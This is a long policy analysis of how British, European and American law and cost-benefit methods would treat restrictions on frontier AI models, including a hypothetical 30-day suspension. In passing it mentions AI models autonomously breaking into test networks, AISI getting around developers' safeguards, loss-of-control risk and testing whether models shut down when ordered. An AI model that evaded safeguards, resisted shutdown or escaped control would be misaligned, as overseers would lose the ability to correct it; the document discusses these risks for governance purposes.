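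Parliament can also write a proportionality requirement into a statute, as it did in the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, which the Treasury used against Bank Mellat. Where neither a Convention right nor a statute requires proportionality, judges generally ask only whether the decision was rational, meaning that a reasonable authority could have made it. They would probably apply this less demanding test if a minister cut AISI's budget or declined to follow its advice.

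British law therefore tends to examine action more closely than inaction, but inaction can also be unlawful. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities of the danger. That warning identified a particular site and a known physical hazard, so it supported a duty to act much more clearly than the AISI directors' letter does.

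The form of a measure also affects whether judges can overturn it. They can quash a minister's order even after Parliament has approved it, as they did in Bank Mellat. They can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention, but they can't strike it down, and it stays in force unless Parliament or ministers change it.

### How far judges defer to ministers

Judges give ministers more latitude on national security and on predictions, because ministers have secret information and specialist advice and answer to Parliament for the result. Lord Sumption allowed the Treasury a large margin of judgment because its case involved both. He also thought the possible consequences of nuclear proliferation were serious enough to justify a precautionary approach. Nobody doubted the importance of the Treasury's aim, but it lost because it couldn't explain its choice of target.

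In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), the UK Supreme Court voted four to one to uphold the government's freezing of the businessman Eugene Shvidler's assets, with Lord Leggatt dissenting. The freeze was part of sanctions meant to put pressure on Russia to end its war against Ukraine. The majority upheld it even though nobody could measure how much one man's frozen assets would add to that pressure.

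A judge would therefore probably be reluctant to overrule AISI on whether a model can break into a network, but could scrutinise much more closely why a minister had restricted one company but not its rival. Because deference depends partly on expertise, a minister who rejected AISI's technical findings without good reasons could expect less deference.

### Suspending a frontier model for 30 days

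The Counter-Terrorism Act is a useful template for a power to suspend an AI model. Before using the Act in response to weapons development abroad, the Treasury had to reasonably believe that the development posed a significant risk to British national interests. It could then order financial firms to make extra checks on a customer, monitor it more closely, report on it or stop dealing with it. Any order expired after a year, and an order to stop dealing lapsed after 28 days unless Parliament approved it.

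Suppose Parliament gave the technology secretary a similar power to bar a developer from offering a frontier model in Britain for 30 days. AISI then finds that a newly released model, which runs only on its developer's servers, can break into well-defended networks by itself. The NCSC wants time to help the operators of power, water and hospital systems fix the weaknesses the model exploits.

Protecting critical infrastructure is plainly important enough to satisfy the first question, and the NCSC's November warning would support the minister's case. The aim should still be specific. If the minister said only that AI was moving too fast, it would be hard to show how a month without one product would help.

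Whether the order is rationally connected to its aim depends on where the attackers are and what else they could use. The order would cut off British customers, but a criminal abroad could keep using the model. It would also take the model away from British security teams that use it to find weaknesses before attackers do. The minister would have a stronger case if the danger came from people in Britain misusing the model, or from British companies letting it act inside their own systems. If the developer had already published the weights, the order would achieve almost nothing. The order also would not stop an American developer from using the model in its own laboratory to build the next one, which is what worries AISI's directors most.

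Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke AISI's Zero Energy network in every run they completed. If the minister suspended only the newer model because of that result, the developer could raise the same objection as the majority in Bank Mellat and argue that its older model posed the same risk. AISI would need to show a relevant difference, for example that the newer model could do the same damage with much less help.

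The developer would probably argue hardest that less intrusive measures would be enough. It could offer to block hacking requests, restrict the riskiest functions to verified customers or report suspicious use. Whether those safeguards are enough depends on how well they work and how quickly someone independent can check them. AISI's record of getting around safeguards would support the minister's case. The developer would reply with newer tests of its current safeguards.

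AISI's testing speed also affects whether 30 days is a sensible length for the suspension. A typical run on Zero Energy takes less than a day, so AISI could retest a repaired model well within a month. But building the network took five months. If the minister wanted AISI to develop a new kind of test during the suspension, the 30 days would probably end before the test was ready, and the minister would have to renew the order without knowing much more.

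The fourth question requires evidence about the harm to the company and the benefit to the public. Bank Mellat estimated its lost revenue at about $25 million a year, or roughly $2 million for every 30 days. The Supreme Court noted that it also lost important banking relationships to competitors. An AI developer could suffer similar lasting damage if customers switched to another model during the suspension and did not return. The minister would need to show what a month's suspension would achieve, such as giving operators time to fix a known list of weaknesses. An exemption for hospitals and security teams that rely on the model would reduce the harm.

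The minister would also need to follow a fair procedure. In Bank Mellat, the Supreme Court held by six to three that the Treasury should have told the bank of its plans and let it respond before acting. The court recognised an exception where consultation would be impractical or would defeat the purpose of the order. Giving a developer a few days' notice might do little harm if the developer controls the model. But if it was about to publish the model's weights, notice could prompt it to publish them immediately, and the minister would have good reason to act without notice.

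The 28-day deadline for parliamentary approval would be too long for a 30-day order, because MPs could vote when only two days remained. The courts would be slower still. The Supreme Court quashed the order against Bank Mellat in June 2013, more than two and a half years after it expired in October 2010. An AI developer would therefore need a judge to lift the suspension temporarily within days. A later victory could bring a ruling and perhaps compensation, but only after the suspension had run its full month.

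On these facts, the minister would probably win if similar models received similar treatment and the developer's proposed safeguards failed an independent test, but would probably lose if the only evidence was the directors' letter, which doesn't identify a dangerous model or explain what a 30-day suspension would achieve.

### Precaution in European law

The precautionary principle allows action against serious harm before the evidence is conclusive. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains when European institutions should use it. Officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and evaluate the science as fully as they can. The principle applies if they still cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. The Commission added that officials should not use the lack of a numerical probability as an excuse for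 inaction, and that they should take account of a minority scientific view if its supporters are credible.

Any measure should then meet six conditions. It should be:

- proportional to the level of protection that the society has chosen
- non-discriminatory
- consistent with similar measures
- based on an examination of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting
- subject to review as the science develops
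- capable of making someone responsible for producing the missing evidence

"Proportional" in the first condition has a different meaning from the one in the British test. A British judge balances the harm to a company against the public benefit. The Commission starts with how much safety the society wants, which it calls a political choice, and tailors the measure to that. It accepts that a total ban may be excessive for one risk and the only possible response to another. It also counts research, public information and even a decision to do nothing as legitimate responses.

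The Commission would keep a precautionary measure in force as long as the science remained inconclusive and the risk was too high to impose on society. This approach suits a slow-moving hazard, but it could keep an AI restriction in place indefinitely if nobody did the research. The last of the six conditions is meant to prevent this. Governments already make companies prove that medicines, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. For other products, officials can shift the burden of proof to the producer only case by case, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*.

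The communication is guidance, and its main concerns are the environment and human, animal and plant health. An AI model that helps someone make a virus easily fits within those concerns. Loss of control over AI agents fits less obviously, at least until someone identifies how the agents' behaviour could lead to physical harm.

European judges have also set a minimum standard of evidence. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, the drug company challenged a European ban on using one of its antibiotics in animal feed. European governments feared that resistance to the drug would pass from animals to people. The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002 (court press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, 2002). The judges rejected all of Pfizer's claims about errors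 in the risk assessment and misuse of the precautionary principle, according to a case summary from UNEP, the UN's environment programme.

The judges did not require conclusive evidence that the risk was real. But *Precautionary principle*, a commentary on the court's case law, records that they ruled out measures based on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk". Officials have to assess how likely the harm is and how serious it would be.

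Pfizer also had support from a scientific committee that had advised the European institutions and did not think the evidence justified a ban. The judges held that the institutions could depart from its advice, but only for reasons of at least the same scientific quality. An EU official who wanted to go further than a scientific advisory body on AI would also need such reasons, and a general fear that powerful AI must eventually escape would not be enough.

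### Safety at work and gross disproportion

British safety law requires more of the business that creates a risk. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed, Lord Justice Asquith explained the duty to make something as safe as is "reasonably practicable". The employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse a precaution only if it shows that these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

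Under the gross disproportion test, a company might have to pay £5 million for a precaution with £1 million of expected safety benefits, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces this law, has not fixed the ratio of cost to benefit above which a precaution is no longer required, though its guidance describes ratios above ten as unlikely. HSE would expect a company to accept a higher ratio when the risk is higher.

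HSE also sets limits above which it normally considers a risk intolerable whatever the benefits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggested a limit of a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It generally considers risks below about 1 in a million acceptable without further measures. For an accident that kills 50 or more people, it proposed a limit of 1 in 5,000 per year.

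The superforecasters put the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, or about 1 in 3,600 per year if spread evenly over 78 years. That is higher than HSE's limit for an event that kills 50 people, and this event would kill hundreds of millions.

The comparison can't show that any developer has exceeded HSE's limit, because HSE wrote that limit for a single major industrial activity and the forecast covers every AI system in the world. The forecast also rests on judgement, whereas engineers can estimate the risk at a chemical plant partly from records of failed valves and past fires. But a minister who accepted even the superforecasters' figure could hardly call the risk negligible by the standards Britain uses for industrial accidents.

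### Significant risk in American law

American law can require much more from the regulator. In the 1980 Benzene case, the US Supreme Court considered a rule that cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had reasoned that benzene causes cancer, that nobody had proved any level safe, and that employers should therefore reduce exposure as far as feasible. The court struck down the rule by five votes to four.

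Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the justices, said that the agency first had to show that the existing level more likely than not posed a significant risk. In his examples, a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. Stevens didn't demand certainty, and he allowed the agency to err on the side of caution if reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

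The case interpreted a workplace safety statute, so it wouldn't automatically govern an AI law. Congress can choose another threshold, such as the "imminent catastrophic risk" in the proposed Frontier Act. Executive Order 12866, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1993, also directs American agencies to regulate only after deciding that the benefits justify the costs, unless a statute requires otherwise. An agency can include benefits that it can't measure, but the analysis is much harder if it can't estimate how much a rule would reduce the chance of disaster.

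### One disputed risk under four standards

Hong and colleagues' inconclusive laboratory trial of AI help for novices shows where these standards differ. Suppose a developer releases a stronger model, AISI finds that it gives novices excellent laboratory advice, and nobody has yet run a new trial. A regulator wants to suspend the model for 30 days.

The Commission's approach would probably allow some action. Scientists have identified a serious harm, tested for it and been unable to determine the risk. AISI's results would take the concern beyond the mere conjecture that the judges in Pfizer rejected as a basis for action. But the Commission would prefer a restriction on dangerous biology questions if it gave the same protection, and it would want someone to run the missing trial. That trial would take months, so a 30-day suspension would end long before it produced results.

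A British judge applying the four questions would probably also focus on the narrower restriction. A minister would struggle to justify suspending the whole model if the developer could reliably block the dangerous answers, but the suspension would be much easier to defend if AISI could still get those answers within hours.

Under the gross disproportion test, the gap in the evidence would mainly be a problem for the developer, which would have to show why further safeguards were not worth their cost. An inconclusive trial alone would not show that. Under the Benzene standard, an American agency would instead have to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. AISI's findings and some cautious assumptions might be enough, but the developer could cite the trial's null result against the agency.

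The standards would be even harder to reconcile on loss of control. The Hugging Face attack could justify a duty to secure tests of AI agents under any of the four standards. The case for banning the training of more capable models would depend on a much longer chain of events, most of which nobody has observed. European judges might find parts of that chain too hypothetical, and an American agency would find it very hard to show that the whole chain was more likely than not. Courts might defer more to a British minister because the feared harm is so severe, but the minister would still have to explain how a ban in Britain would reduce the risk from models trained elsewhere.

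## How should a government weigh a small, disputed chance of a very large harm?

A restriction on an AI company can be lawful and still cost more than it is worth. Since nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is, officials can instead work out how much a measure would have to reduce the likelihood to justify its cost. If a measure costs £1 billion a year and the event would kill 1% of the British population, the measure would have to reduce the likelihood by about 0.07 percentage points a year. Two published analyses support spending large sums on prevention, but the justified spending in one of them ranges from nothing to more than a quarter of national income, depending on assumptions nobody can check. Officials can also use decision rules that don't require a probability, though these help in fewer cases than it might seem.

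### The break-even calculation

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A one in a hundred chance of losing £1,000 has an expected cost of £10, so someone who goes by expected value would pay up to £10 to get rid of it. The same reasoning gives the break-even probability, the smallest cut in the chance of a harm at which a measure is worth its cost:

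break-even probability = yearly cost of the measure ÷ cost of the harm

Officials therefore need a money value for deaths. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising spending and regulation, tells them to use the value of a prevented fatality. This value reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, rather than the price of a life. Those amounts are added up until the reductions would prevent one death on average.

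The current official figure is in the UK Department for Transport's *TAG data book*. The Health and Safety Executive's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives a separate figure of £2,264,000 for the cost of a fatal injury, in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of that is the human cost and the rest is financial. A round £2 million keeps the arithmetic simple.

About 69 million people live in the UK, so an event that killed 1% of them would kill 690,000. If each life is valued at £2 million, the loss is £1.38 trillion. The measure, at £1 billion a year, is therefore worth its cost if it cuts the yearly chance of the event by about 1 in 1,380, or 0.07 percentage points. This is equivalent to each resident paying about £14.50 a year to reduce their own chance of dying by about seven in a million.

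Few measures would remove the whole risk. If this one removed a tenth of it, the risk would have to be about 0.7% a year, or about 7% over a decade, to justify the measure. Anyone who supports it on these grounds alone has to believe either that Britain faces roughly a 7% chance of losing 690,000 people to AI in ten years, or that the measure would remove much more than a tenth of the risk.

The result changes dramatically with the number of deaths:

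| Deaths in the UK | Loss at £2 million each | Break-even cut in yearly chance | Yearly risk needed if the measure removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | £20 billion | 5 points | 50% |
| 690,000 | £1.38 trillion | 0.07 points | 0.7% |
| 6.9 million | £13.8 trillion | 0.007 points | 0.07% |

An event that killed 10,000 people would be one of the worst disasters in modern British history, but hardly anyone thinks AI has a 50% chance of causing one in any given year. An event that killed 50 people, the threshold in some AI laws, would be a loss of £100 million, so a measure costing £1 billion a year would have to prevent ten such events a year to justify its cost. A disclosure duty costing £5 million a year would be much easier to justify, since it would only have to cut the yearly chance of one such event by five percentage points.

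The UK government's Green Book already requires this break-even figure, which it calls a "switching value", for any option that officials recommend. When officials use it to assess a benefit they can't express in money, they should also explain, based on past evidence, whether the required value is likely. There is no past evidence of the right kind for an AI catastrophe, so somebody has to judge how likely the value is without it.

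### What moves the answer

The value assigned to a prevented death affects the result less than people might expect. Using HSE's figure lowers the break-even cut for 690,000 deaths from 0.072 points to 0.064. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, roughly four times the British one, and using it would lower the break-even cut to under 0.02 points.

There is also a precedent for placing a higher value on preventing deaths in large accidents. In 2002 a transport minister told MPs that his department used £1.14 million per death, in 2000 prices, to assess road and rail investments (Hansard, 2002). The rail industry used £3.46 million for preventing accidents with several deaths, or where the risk was close to intolerable, according to another answer in Hansard. A similar tripling today would cut the break-even probability to a third. The case for it depends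 on whether 100 deaths in one accident are worse than 100 in separate ones. For a mass-casualty event they probably are, because hospitals and emergency services could fail, causing more deaths.

Including economic damage changes the calculation little when many people die. If the event that killed 690,000 people also cost £300 billion, roughly a tenth of Britain's yearly output, the break-even cut would fall only from 0.07 percentage points to 0.06. But if a cyberattack killed nobody and cost £50 billion, the measure would have to cut the yearly chance of the attack by two percentage points to break even. Claiming a cut that large is easier to defend for a cyberattack than for loss of control, because the NCSC has warned of an attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

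A delay before the protection takes effect also makes little difference. The Green Book discounts future effects on life and health by 1.5% a year, compared with 3.5% for most other costs and benefits in the first 30 years. If ministers paid £1 billion now and the protection arrived in ten years, the cut in risk needed to break even would rise from 0.072 to 0.084 percentage points.

The most important number is usually the share of the risk that the measure removes. The superforecasters' estimate of the chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 is about 0.027% a year if spread evenly, and the AI experts' estimate is about 0.15%. If such an event would kill a tenth of the British population, a £1 billion measure would have to remove just over a quarter of the risk to justify its cost on the superforecasters' figure, and about a twentieth on the experts'. One country's law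 seems unlikely to remove a quarter of a worldwide risk. A £100 million measure would have to remove less than 3% even on the lower figure, so the two groups could more easily agree on it.

This also makes the calculation easy to manipulate. An official who wants a measure to pass can assume that it removes 10% of the risk, an opponent can assume 0.1%, and neither can prove the other wrong. Ministers could limit this by publishing the break-even figure before anyone estimates the risk, and by having one group estimate the risk and another estimate the measure's effect. The Green Book already requires officials to correct for optimism bias by raising their cost estimates and lowering their benefit estimates. These safeguards don't make the numbers accurate, but they make it harder to choose them after seeing the result.

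### How much would prevention be worth?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply standard cost-benefit analysis to American spending on preventing catastrophes from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They count only catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. Relying mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the combined risk at about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over the next decade. They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and, they believe, cut the risk for that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

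They calculate that if 5 billion out of fewer than 9 billion people died, each American would have at least a five in nine chance of being among them. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. With assumptions they consider more reasonable, including a cut of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

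The argument's weak point is its claim that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley call this a low bar and illustrate what it means, but they acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 points, one-thirtieth of their estimate for the decade. For someone who thinks the risk is a tenth as large, the package would have to remove about a third of it to break even.

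The package also includes very little spending on AI. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety research and governance, while more than nine-tenths of the costs they itemise are for defences against pandemics. They justify those defences separately. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another pandemic like it by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so a government could accept this argument without believing any forecast about AI.

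On the same cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would break even if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000 over the decade. That is a strong argument for paying for research but a much weaker one for stopping a model, because the main downside of stopping a model is that people would lose its benefits.

A common objection to this reasoning is that if the stakes are large enough, even a minuscule probability outweighs everything else. This is a serious problem for anyone who counts the lives of all possible future people. If there could be 10 trillion of them, and each life were worth £2 million, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth £20 billion. Shulman and Thornley reject counting lives this way as a basis for government policy, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept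 it.

The objection has much less force if a government counts only its present population. Under the official method, the deaths of all 69 million people in Britain would count as a loss of £138 trillion, so reducing the chance of that by one in a billion would be worth only £138,000. Shulman and Thornley's case still holds under this restriction, because they calculate that about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive.

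In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones also leaves future generations out of his main calculation. He begins with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year.

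In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, then face a single risk of extinction. In the main case, that risk is 1% without safety spending. Spending could cut the risk by at most half, and spending a full year's GDP would cut it by a quarter. Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP each year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk were 2%, the best share would be 23.2%. If the initial risk were 1% but future generations were given modest weight, it would be 29.5%.

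Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, and about two-thirds of the runs supported spending at least 1%. But in a third of the runs the best amount was zero. As an approximation, some spending is worthwhile only if

share of removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP × number of years × willingness to pay > 1

Willingness to pay here means the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, as a fraction of a year's GDP. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is well worth it. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

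The spending the model recommends therefore depends heavily on whose estimate of AI risk is used. Spread evenly to 2100, the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction is about 0.4% per decade, for which Jones's equation gives spending of roughly 5% of GDP a year. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05% per decade, for which the equation gives zero spending. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

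The zero also depends on how much risk the spending is assumed to remove. In Jones's main case, the first 1% of a year's GDP, nearly $300 billion in the United States, would remove only about 0.7% of the removable risk. If governments could achieve the same reduction with a few billion dollars' worth of testing and security, some spending would be worthwhile even on the superforecasters' figure. A government unsure whether prevention works should therefore look for cheap measures first, rather than set aside a share of GDP and then look for ways to spend it.

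### Growth, delay and learning

Those estimates assume that AI development will go ahead. In a 2024 paper, Jones considered how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. In the simplest version of his model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. At the start, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, and this ratio rises as people get richer and have more to lose. They should stop using AI when the ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

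The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income fades as people get richer, and a modest change in this assumption about human preferences greatly changes the risk they should accept. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they should continue for 40 years, by which time they would be about 55 times richer and would have run a 33% risk of extinction. If the benefit fades faster, as Jones assumes in his later paper on spending, they should stop after four and a half years, by which time they would be 57% richer and would have run a risk of about 4%.

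Jones also found that people might reasonably accept quite large risks if AI reduced mortality, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra income. For example, someone might have 40 years left to live, but 80 if AI cured most diseases. If she cared only about her expected years of life, she would accept up to a 50% chance that AI would kill her immediately.

But governments rarely have to choose between AI now and no AI ever. *The AI Dilemma*, a summary and extension of Jones's paper for non-economists, adds the possibility of growth without AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. It also adds the option of pausing for safety work. Suppose the same woman faces a 10% risk, and a year's delay would take away one of her 80 years. She should prefer the delay if it would reduce the risk to below about 8.9%. So although she would accept a 50% risk rather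 than lose AI altogether, she should wait a year to reduce a 10% risk by little more than one percentage point.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) reaches a related conclusion about ordinary misuse. It models a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but might prove harmful, while society learns more about the danger over time. In this model, society should adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. Companies left to themselves can get this wrong because they don't pay for all the damage they might cause.

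Their most surprising result is that faster progress can justify slower adoption when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A more capable system does more good in a hospital or a bank, but misuse can also do more damage there, and the hospital may not be able to go back to its old way of working. Quartz reported that they tentatively advised combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

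This argument depends on the assumption that society will learn while it waits. If people discover harms mainly by using a technology, slow adoption also slows learning. A government could allow early use where mistakes are easy to correct, such as in drafting letters, and hold back where they are not, such as in running a power station. Gans (2024), who studies the same question, also points to the drawbacks of uncertainty about future rules. He cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it appeared that legal liability might be extended.

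### When the least likely outcome decides everything

The calculations so far each assume one size of catastrophe, but AI could cause disasters of many sizes. Suppose the yearly chance is 1 in 100 for an event that kills 10,000 people in Britain, 1 in 1,000 for one that kills 690,000, and 1 in 10,000 for one that kills everybody. The expected yearly losses are £200 million, £1.4 billion and £13.8 billion, so the least likely event accounts for about 90% of the total. If its chance were one in a million instead, the total would fall from £15.4 billion to £1.7 billion. AISI could not run any test to find out which of those two probabilities was right.

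The economist Martin Weitzman studied an extreme case of this problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008). According to what he called the dismal theorem, the expected loss from extreme outcomes has no upper limit under certain conditions, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis then breaks down.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a catastrophe could cut people's consumption to a half, a quarter, an eighth, and so on. An extra pound is worth more to people who have less, and on a common assumption each halving of consumption makes it four times as valuable. If each further halving is half as likely as the one before, it adds 4 × ½ = 2 times as much to the expected value of an extra pound, so the total grows without limit. If each is only an eighth as likely, it adds 4 × ⅛ = ½ as much, and the total is finite.

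The first case has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman argued that fat tails arise naturally when people don't understand a system well enough to narrow down how bad the damage could be. More evidence helps, but extreme outcomes are rare by definition, so there is still little evidence about them. Weitzman was writing about the climate, but his argument applies at least as well to AI systems that nobody has built yet.

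Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and people have to be so averse to extreme loss that an extra pound becomes infinitely valuable as their consumption approaches zero. Real people don't behave that way, since they accept a small chance of death for a modest gain when they drive to work. Once an analyst puts a finite value on the worst outcome, as the British method does with its £138 trillion limit, the loss is no longer infinite.

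Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the particular form he had given them, and that seems the right way to read his exchange with Nordhaus. Nordhaus showed that governments don't have to give up cost-benefit analysis whenever they can imagine a terrible outcome. But a finite limit doesn't solve the problem in the British example, where one unmeasurable probability changed the expected loss ninefold. Officials should show ministers the result both with and without the most extreme outcome. If a measure passes either way, they don't need to settle the argument about that outcome.

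### Deciding without a probability

The British government already does some of its planning without probabilities. The Green Book accepts that officials can't assign probabilities to its climate scenarios, and tells them to test long-lived projects against both 2°C and 4°C of warming. For defence, where the benefits are hard to value in money, officials typically compare the cost of different ways of achieving the same result. Both methods could help with AI, but neither shows how much protection the country should buy.

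Maximin is a more demanding rule. It means comparing the worst outcome of each option and choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general guide to life it is hopeless, since anyone who followed it would never cross a road. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), adapted conditions from John Rawls under which it could still be reasonable:

1. Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or have good reason to distrust the ones they have.
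2. They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option would guarantee.
3. The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats they consider are realistic.

Loss of control of AI meets the first condition and, in its extreme forms, the third. People disagree about whether it meets the fourth, because some think the full path to catastrophe is realistic and others think it is merely imaginable. A general ban has the most difficulty with the second condition, because someone with an incurable disease cares a lot about the medical discoveries that AI might produce, and the status quo isn't a safe minimum for her. Gardiner's conditions fit a smaller sacrifice much better, such as waiting a month for a new model while testers check whether it shuts down when ordered to.

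Maximin also requires an option that avoids the worst outcome. If Britain banned the training of frontier models but other countries didn't, a catastrophe could still reach Britain from abroad. The worst outcome would be the same with or without the ban, so maximin would give ministers no reason to prefer either. The rule might support an effective international agreement, but it can't support a national measure simply because the danger is enormous.

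The strongest version of the precautionary principle calls for regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that this version forbids every available choice. For example, releasing a powerful AI model could help criminals attack hospitals, but withholding it could deny hospitals the best tool for finding their weaknesses, or delay a treatment that would save patients. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid both. Sunstein argued that people think it gives clear advice because they notice some risks and overlook others.

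The objection applies to demands for absolute safety, but not to every kind of precaution. Sunstein himself proposed a narrower rule for catastrophic risks. He thought it could make sense for regulators to guard against the worst outcomes when they can't assign probabilities to them, provided they also consider the cost of the precautions and any new dangers the precautions would create. He wanted regulators to look for the cheapest effective protection and consider who bears the cost.

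Sunstein's rule is more useful to a minister than maximin because it allows for degrees. Paying for better security around a model's weights would reduce several of the worst outcomes and create few new dangers. A ban on cyber-capable models would reduce one danger but might increase another by weakening defenders. However, the rule gives no precise point at which the cost becomes too high, so ministers would still have to use their judgement, perhaps with a break-even figure to show their assumptions.

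### The value of keeping a choice open

Sometimes a government can avoid betting on a disputed probability because it will soon know more. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until then. Suppose a company wants to install an AI system in Britain's power grid. There is a 90% chance that the system is safe and will bring £10 billion in benefits, and a 10% chance that it will cause a net loss of £50 billion before anyone can remove it. Installing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × £10 billion − 0.1 × £50 billion = £4 billion.

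Now suppose a year of testing would show for certain whether the system is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefits of a safe one to £8 billion. The government would then approve the system only if it were safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × £8 billion = £7.2 billion. The delay is worth £3.2 billion even though the system is probably safe.

Installing the system now becomes the better choice if operators could remove a dangerous system quickly. If that limited the net loss to £5 billion, installing now would be worth £8.5 billion, more than waiting. Installing now is also better if nobody learned anything from the year of testing. The government would then face the same gamble a year later with smaller benefits, and the expected value of waiting would fall to £2.2 billion.

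That last case matters for any proposal to pause. In March 2023, according to the Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*, more than 1,000 researchers and executives called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Option value could support such a pause if researchers planned to use those months to learn something that would change what the laboratories did next. Without such a plan, a pause would mostly postpone the same decision. The UK government recommends real options analysis, the formal version of this method, for uncertain projects that are hard to reverse, but warns that the probabilities it uses can create a false sense of accuracy.

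Action and inaction can both have irreversible effects. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back, so a short delay for testing preserves the option of withholding them. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, allowing the release and watching what happens is more reasonable. But a restriction can do permanent damage if researchers move abroad or a company cancels a planned laboratory. An expiry date reduces that danger only if people believe the rule will expire.

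Option value can also justify acting early. AISI needed five months to build its Zero Energy network, so a government that started building such a test only after an alarming result would spend months without it when it needed it most. Training inspectors and agreeing on access with developers also take time. This preparation costs money even if no catastrophe ever threatens, but it doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model, and ministers can cut it back if the danger turns out to be small.

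## What happened when governments acted on, or ignored, earlier official warnings?

In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a flu epidemic that never came. British ministers made the opposite mistake over BSE, or mad cow disease, when they kept telling people that beef was safe as evidence grew that it might not be. Before Covid-19, Britain prepared for the wrong disease. Governments coped better with early genetic engineering and the volcanic ash of 2010, because they could loosen strict rules once they knew more. These cases are not evidence of whether AISI's directors are right about AI, but they show several ways a government can make a bad decision in response to an uncertain warning.

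### The epidemic that never came

In early 1976, a flu outbreak killed a recruit at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. Laboratory tests identified his virus as swine flu. Investigators confirmed 13 cases and estimated from blood samples that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, but they found no spread outside the camp. Scientists believed that a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Few people under 50 were likely to have any immunity.

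The following year a new health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, to review the government's response. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) found that most members of the government's vaccine committee had put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but had not discussed these figures with one another. After the committee met, David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Califano's predecessor, David Mathews, met Sencer and then told the budget director that projections showed the virus killing a million Americans that year. This was only five days after the committee met, and the evidence had not changed. Burnham's "tipping point" was a similar but much milder exaggeration.

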